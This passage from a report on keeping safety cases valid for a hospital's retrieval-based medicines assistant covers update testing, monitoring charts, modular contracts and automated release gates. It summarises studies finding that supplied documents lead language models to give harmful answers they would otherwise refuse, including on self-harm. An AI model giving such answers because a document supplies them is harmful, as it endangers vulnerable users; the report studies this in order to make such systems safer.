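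The cumulative limit addresses the concern raised at the workshop about small changes. An update that affects 2% of questions uses up 2% × 5% = 0.1 percentage points of the limit, so five such updates trigger a full test, as does a single update that affects 10%. Allowing three errors in the 400 answers keeps the upper limit on the overall failure rate just below 2%, and an assistant that was wrong 2% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of passing. If weekly updates each affected 2% of questions, pharmacists would spend about 80 hours a year on the random samples and 70 on the full tests, compared with about 350 hours for reading all 400 answers every week.

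A regulator might still object that "the issuer's new version" is not a specific change, because nobody knows what a future guideline will contain. The hospital could reply that the plan limits which issuers, drugs and patients an update can involve and what share of answers it can affect, and that staff test each update before release. A regulator would probably accept this more readily for leaflets than for dosing information where an error could be fatal.

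### Monitoring after release

The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they carry out a plan. NHS England's team intended to use a control chart, which plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The hospital could chart how often the assistant declines to answer. It receives about 274 questions a day, and if it normally declines 2% of them, the usual upper limit for the chart is

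np + 3√(np(1 − p)) = 5.5 + 3 × 2.3 ≈ 12.4

where n is the number of questions and p the normal rate. Thirteen refusals in a day would therefore raise an alarm. That would catch a half-empty index within hours, but an answer that has lost its warning isn't a refusal, so the chart would not register it.

Counting how often the retriever returns each important passage would work better for that fault. If the painkiller warning usually reaches the generator eight times a month, it would be absent by chance in only about one month in 3,000 (e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.03%). Software monitoring 1,000 such passages would raise a false alarm about once every three months. The method is much weaker for rarely used passages, which may include the warning about the most unusual poison. A passage that normally appears once a month will be absent by chance in 37% of months.

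The way people use the software can provide other signals. NHS England's team proposed tracking "edit depth", the number of changes a clinician makes to a summary before accepting it. A rise may mean that the summaries have got worse, but a fall is harder to interpret, because the summaries may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking them. Nurses don't edit the hospital assistant's answers, but the software could record how often they open the cited source. A fall in that number would be just as ambiguous.

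The team also concluded that watching for unexpected inputs and acting quickly on users' feedback would detect changes better than scores from a language model. For the hospital, that means logging questions about drugs that no document covers, and giving nurses a button that sends a doubtful answer to the pharmacist on duty. If the pharmacist confirms an error, the hospital should look up the snapshot that produced the answer and find everyone who received the same advice.

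## Which assurance arguments carry over to these assistants, and which fail?

The hospital's specimen plan depends on the argument that if an update is of a permitted kind and passes its tests, the assistant remains safe enough to use. An assurance case sets out such an argument in full, so people can see which parts an update undermines.

### What a lower dose does to the case

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid describe four elements of a safety case (an assurance case about safety). Requirements are the claims the case must establish. Evidence consists of test results and analyses. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones. Context is the assumptions behind the claims, such as who uses the system and which version they use.

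A change spreads along the links between these elements. Doubt about a piece of evidence also casts doubt on the claims that rely on it. A change in context reaches further, because it affects the claim it belongs to and everything beneath that claim.

The outline below is a short case for the hospital's assistant. The marks show its state just after the maximum dose of drug A falls from 40 mg to 20 mg and the new guideline enters the index. A cross means the update has made the item wrong or out of date, a question mark means the item depends on an item with a cross, and a tick means the item is still valid.

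- Claim 1: The assistant is acceptably safe for looking up medicines advice on the wards. **?**
  - Context: The users are doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and the patients are adults. **✓**
  - Claim 2: The documents are correct and current. **?**
    - Evidence: The document register, which lists the 40 mg guideline as current. **✗**
  - Claim 3: The assistant answers correctly from these documents. **?**
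    - Context: The wards use the snapshot that the pharmacists tested. **✗**
    - Evidence: The results on the 400 test questions. **?**
  - Claim 4: No answer gives a dose above the safe maximum. **?**
    - Context: The filter's table of maximum doses. **✗**
    - Evidence: Tests of the filter's code. **?**
  - Claim 5: Staff notice most of the remaining errors. **?**
    - Assumption: A wrong dose looks wrong to an experienced nurse. **✗**
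    - Evidence: An exercise with planted errors. **?**

The last cross is easy to miss. A nurse who has given 40 mg for years will think that dose is normal, so staff are least likely to notice this error just after the limit falls.

The question marks show where the change might have done damage, and an engineer then decides where it has. The results for the 378 questions with unchanged prompts still describe the assistant's behaviour, but the other 22 questions need new tests. The tests of the filter's code remain valid once someone corrects the table. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to record their reasons whenever they decide that a change has no effect, and the comparison of old and new prompts is a good record of this kind.

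To repair the case, the hospital can weaken a claim, narrow the context or find new evidence. For instance, it could have the software show the guideline itself for any question about drug A until someone has repeated the 22 tests. A repair can also create new problems. If the hospital withdraws the old training handout, lower-ranked passages take its place in the prompts, and the engineer has to compare the prompts again.

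A case withstands change better if its claims have some margin and more than one kind of support. In one of Kelly and McDermid's examples, a reactor's shutdown system has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a longest possible response time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. When engineers find a flaw in the analysis tool, the test results still support the claim, with a margin of 2.6 seconds. The hospital also has several kinds of support for its claim about doses, but the expected answer, the filter's table and the nurses' expectations all came from the 40 mg guideline, so one revision to that guideline undermines all three.

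Software can trace the links, as in the tool described in fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance*. When an engineer marks an item as challenged, the tool flags the other items that might be affected, and the engineer reviews them. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, which described 26 approaches to keeping safety cases up to date. It found that these approaches tend to flag more items than a change affects, and that companies still did the work by hand. With daily updates, too many flags would be a serious nuisance. If the hospital named the exact snapshot in the context of Claim 1, every corrected spelling mistake would cause the whole case to be flagged for review.

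### Are approved documents and a safe generator enough?

The hospital might hope to avoid most of this by splitting the case in two. The generator's maker would show that the generator is safe, and the hospital would show that its documents are correct. After an update, only the documents would need checking. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this reasoning as typical of traditional engineering: "if all components are safe, the system is safe".

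In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 language models, with and without retrieval. For the retrieval runs, a keyword search supplied five passages from Wikipedia. Retrieval generally made the models less safe, although 94.7% of the retrieved documents were safe. The unsafe documents were too few to account for the increase in harmful answers. The researchers suggest that harmless passages can lead a model to bring up harmful knowledge from its training.

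A later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), found the effect of harmless passages less general. It put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models under four conditions. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so a poor search could not hide a problem. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful information accurately.

| Model | No documents | Documents containing the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Random harmless documents |
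|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automatic judges also decided by majority vote whether each answer was harmful. By that measure, documents on the topic clearly increased harmful answers only from Qwen. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, and the researchers ran the questions once, so small differences are weak evidence.

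The two studies may differ partly because of what counts as a safe passage. The documents containing the answers were ordinary Wikipedia articles, and some of the passages that An and colleagues counted as safe may also have contained useful details. If so, using documents that look harmless does not guarantee a harmless answer.

A model's safety without documents also did not reliably predict its safety with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when the documents contained the answer or were on the topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that the results of safety tests without retrieval do not carry over to systems that use it.

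Both studies measured responses to harmful requests, not wrong doses. The hospital has some reason to worry about such requests too, because its guideline on poisoning may list fatal amounts, which doctors need. A generator that would refuse to give those amounts from its own knowledge may give them when an approved document supplies them. In the second study, Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when the documents contained the answer.

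For wrong advice, the lost warning on drug B is a more direct counterexample, because the fault arose in selecting passages, a step that neither half of the divided argument covers.

### A contract between the parts

Modular safety cases can work, but they require more than two separate claims. Kelly developed them in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001) for aircraft computers that run many functions and can be reconfigured. Writing a new case for every configuration would cost too much, so engineers write a module for each part. Each module lists the claims it supports, its evidence, its context, and what it needs from other modules. Engineers may combine two modules only if one supplies what the other needs and their evidence and context are consistent.

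Under Kelly's rule, the hospital could not have taken its shortcut. If the generator's maker tested it without documents, that condition is part of the context of the generator's safety claim. The hospital puts five passages in every prompt, so its context conflicts with the maker's. An and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the shortcut, not against modular cases in general.

Kelly also treats independence as a claim that needs its own argument. Showing that each function of an aircraft computer is safe supports a claim about the whole computer only if the functions don't interfere with each other. According to Bate and Kelly (2003), engineers have to design the system with properties such as independence in mind. The hospital's documents interfere with each other because their passages compete for the same five places.

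The hospital could reduce this interference by labelling every passage with the drugs it concerns and, when a question names a drug, searching only passages with that label. The paragraph on drug A and kidney function could then no longer displace the warning about drug B. A passage about both drugs would need both labels, and the search would still have to cover every passage when a question names no drug.

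A contract that rescued the divided argument completely would have to cover the prompt. Call a prompt sound if it contains every current passage the answer needs and no superseded one. The contract would then have two parts:

- the documents and the retriever produce a sound prompt for every question within the assistant's purpose;
- the generator gives a correct and complete answer to every sound prompt.

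If both hold, every answer is correct. But the hospital can check the retriever only on questions it has recorded, and nobody can verify the generator for every sound prompt.

A statistical version is possible. If at most a share a of prompts are unsound, and the generator answers at most a share b of the sound ones wrongly, then

share of wrong answers ≤ a + b.

Suppose the hospital draws 400 questions at random from its log, and every prompt is sound and every answer correct. The upper limits on a and b are then about 0.75% each, so their sum is 1.5%. Testing the complete assistant on the same 400 questions gives a limit of 0.75% without a contract. Splitting the argument would save work if b stayed valid after an update, but b is an average over the prompts that the old documents produced, so the part of b that comes from changed prompts needs new tests.

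The contract would still help locate faults. If the hospital's assistant failed a test even though the prompt was sound, that would suggest a fault in the generator, while an unsound prompt would suggest a fault in the documents or the search. In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate and colleagues argue that contracts also make ordinary software cheaper to change, because developers know which constraints a changed part must meet.

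### What the other arguments need

An argument from a controlled process has a similar gap. Lee and colleagues divide the general argument into two claims, that the system follows a safety framework and that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. Navigation databases nearly satisfy the second because engineers have verified the software for all permitted data. In the hospital, a good approval process supports the claim that the guideline is right, but gives little evidence about what the assistant does with it.

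Unchanged evidence is a much stronger basis, provided the whole prompt and the generator are the same, but it can still mislead if the right answer has changed. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, point out that changes in a system's operation or surroundings, as well as its design, can invalidate evidence. For example, a new national dose limit would invalidate an approved answer even before anyone had edited a document.

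Earlier service has little force as an argument for any question whose prompt has changed. The argument is that the new snapshot is safe because it is almost the same as the old one, which was safe, but similar documents do not ensure similar answers.

Testing, independent checkers and human review do not assume that the assistant's parts are independent or that its documents stay the same. They depend on more practical conditions, and fail mainly when people forget to update the reference used to check answers.

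| Argument | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Approved documents and a safe generator make a safe assistant | Fails | It would need the full contract on prompts, which nobody can verify |
| A controlled process gives correct documents | Carries over | Staff follow the process and look for old copies of changed facts |
| A controlled process gives correct answers | Fails | It would need a generator verified for every permitted document |
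| An unchanged prompt keeps its earlier test results | Carries over under conditions | The generator and server are unchanged, and the approved answer is still right |
| Tests show that errors are rare | Carries over under conditions | The sample is fresh and random, the expected answers are current, and the tests use the snapshot that staff will use |
| The old snapshot served well | Fails for changed prompts | For unchanged prompts, someone must have been likely to notice errors |
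| An independent checker stops bad answers | Carries over under conditions | The checker has current data of its own, answers cannot bypass it, and the claim covers only faults it can detect |
| Staff catch the remaining errors | Carries over under conditions | The hospital has measured how often they do, separately for missing warnings |

Several of these conditions have to be checked after every update, which is a lot of work to do by hand.

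### Assurance cases that update themselves

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao (2026) proposes automating much of the assurance work. In this framework, each piece of evidence becomes a software-readable record that names and describes a property and gives the measure, the value and the conditions. The record contains a hash that ties the evidence to one exact file. When someone changes a file, rules recalculate the values for everything that depends on it, and a gate blocks the release if a value breaks the policy. The linked records form what Zhao calls a "living" safety case.

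The case study concerns a retrieval chatbot. It starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate and adds 2,000 from a less reliable source that are 80% accurate. The rule takes an average weighted by the number of documents:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The software records the new value without anyone having to check the merged collection. However, 92% is the accuracy of the documents, not of the answers. If half of the users' questions drew on the new documents, the information behind the answers would be about 87.5% accurate.

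A worse problem is that the calculated accuracy can rise while an answer gets worse. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 passages are 95% accurate and it adds the twelve correct passages of the new guideline. The calculated accuracy rises to 95.006%, but the answer on drug B loses its warning. If all twelve passages were wrong, the figure would fall only to 94.9%, and the update would still pass a 90% minimum.

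In the case study, the chatbot counts as "truthful" if its data is accurate enough and its search finds enough of the right documents. This definition doesn't cover what the generator writes. The example policy tests the generator separately, but for whether it resists attempts to make it break its rules. An assistant could therefore meet every requirement even if it received both versions of the guideline and combined them into "20 mg, or 40 mg if a doctor agrees".

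Monitoring after release also checks the answers themselves. In the example, the error rate rises from 2% to 5% in a sample of 1,000 answers. The policy is to raise an alarm at 3% and restore the previous version above 4%. Fifty errors in 1,000 answers give a 95% interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%. The whole interval is above 3%, so the alarm is justified, but it extends below 4%, so the case for restoring the previous version is less clear. Xiaofei Zhao suggests that the likely cause is users asking about topics the documents don't cover well. The previous version would probably handle those topics no better, and in the hospital it might bring back the 40 mg dose.

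Xiaofei Zhao describes the case study as a proof of concept. It illustrates how the records, rules and gate fit together, but it does not compare the calculated values with measured answers, so it provides no evidence that these values would predict the effect of a real update.

Other self-updating cases depend on stronger evidence. Wei and colleagues built one for an underwater vehicle, with a tool that repeats mathematical proofs about the vehicle's safety controller when the design changes. The case can also take in data while the vehicle operates. The proofs rely on a description of the controller in a formal language, and engineers have no comparable description of what a language model does with a paragraph of medical advice.

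Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, which they want to connect to continuous testing. One of their claim types that suits the hospital well is that a system is safe within tested limits, detects when it has left them, and then switches to something safer. The hospital could apply this to additions by checking the age of each passage in the prompt. If any passage is newer than the last approved tests, the software could show the current guideline instead of an answer.

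That rule would have caught the lost warning, because the passage that displaced it was new. It would miss changes that bring only old passages into a prompt, as some deletions and edits do. To catch those, the software would also have to detect untested combinations of passages.

### Can a gate tell whether the argument still holds?

A gate compares numbers with preset limits. The numbers may all be within those limits even when the reasoning that connects them to safety no longer applies. For example, every automatic check in the hospital's case could pass if the register, the expected answers and the dose table all still contained 40 mg. The case also assumes that nurses notice wrong doses, but no number measures whether they do.

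Kelly and McDermid had this difficulty in mind when they wrote that a tool cannot assess the impact of a change mechanically. They wanted software to prompt the engineer to consider every possible effect, but leave the decision to the engineer. Cârlan and colleagues found a related limit in approaches that generate assurance cases from formal proofs. These approaches don't show how new evidence affects the rest of the argument if the case has never referred to that evidence. An example would be a report that nurses have stopped opening the cited sources.

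Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to safety cases for the most capable AI systems that treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems when testing it for release. They want the case to show how people identified and reduced hazards throughout the system's life, and they warn against "paper safety", in which a case merely confirms a decision. An automatic gate for knowledge-base changes could produce such cases very quickly.

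One reply is Xiaofei Zhao's suggestion to keep the gate closed until experts have signed a review of any questions that are hard to measure. This helps if the expert has time to think. A pharmacist who has to sign every working day will probably start signing without reading, so the hospital should ask for a signature only when an update changes advice about a dangerous drug or contradicts an assumption in the assurance case.

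A language model could also review the argument. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes this, using formal rules for what a reviewer should look for. Human reviewers could use the help, since the paper notes that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. A model might well find a claim without evidence, or two parts of the case that give different doses. It would be less likely to detect that nurses are used to the old dose unless somebody had written that down.

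Defenders of automation can also point out that maintaining an assurance case by hand is often worse. The case may sit unread for months while the documents change every day. Software that detects a mismatch between the tested snapshot and the one in use on the wards would at least alert the hospital that its evidence is out of date.

The most convincing reply is that people can approve the argument once for a defined class of updates, and the gate can then check whether each update belongs to the class. This works when software can test the conditions for belonging. The hospital could reasonably let the gate by itself approve a spelling correction that changes no logged prompt. For the new dose, the software can identify the 22 changed prompts, but a pharmacist has to decide what the right answers are and whether the reasons for trusting the assistant still apply.

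Software should therefore have more freedom to withdraw support from a claim than to restore it. If it wrongly changes a tick to a question mark, someone loses a few minutes checking, but the opposite mistake may lead a nurse to act on an answer that nobody has checked.
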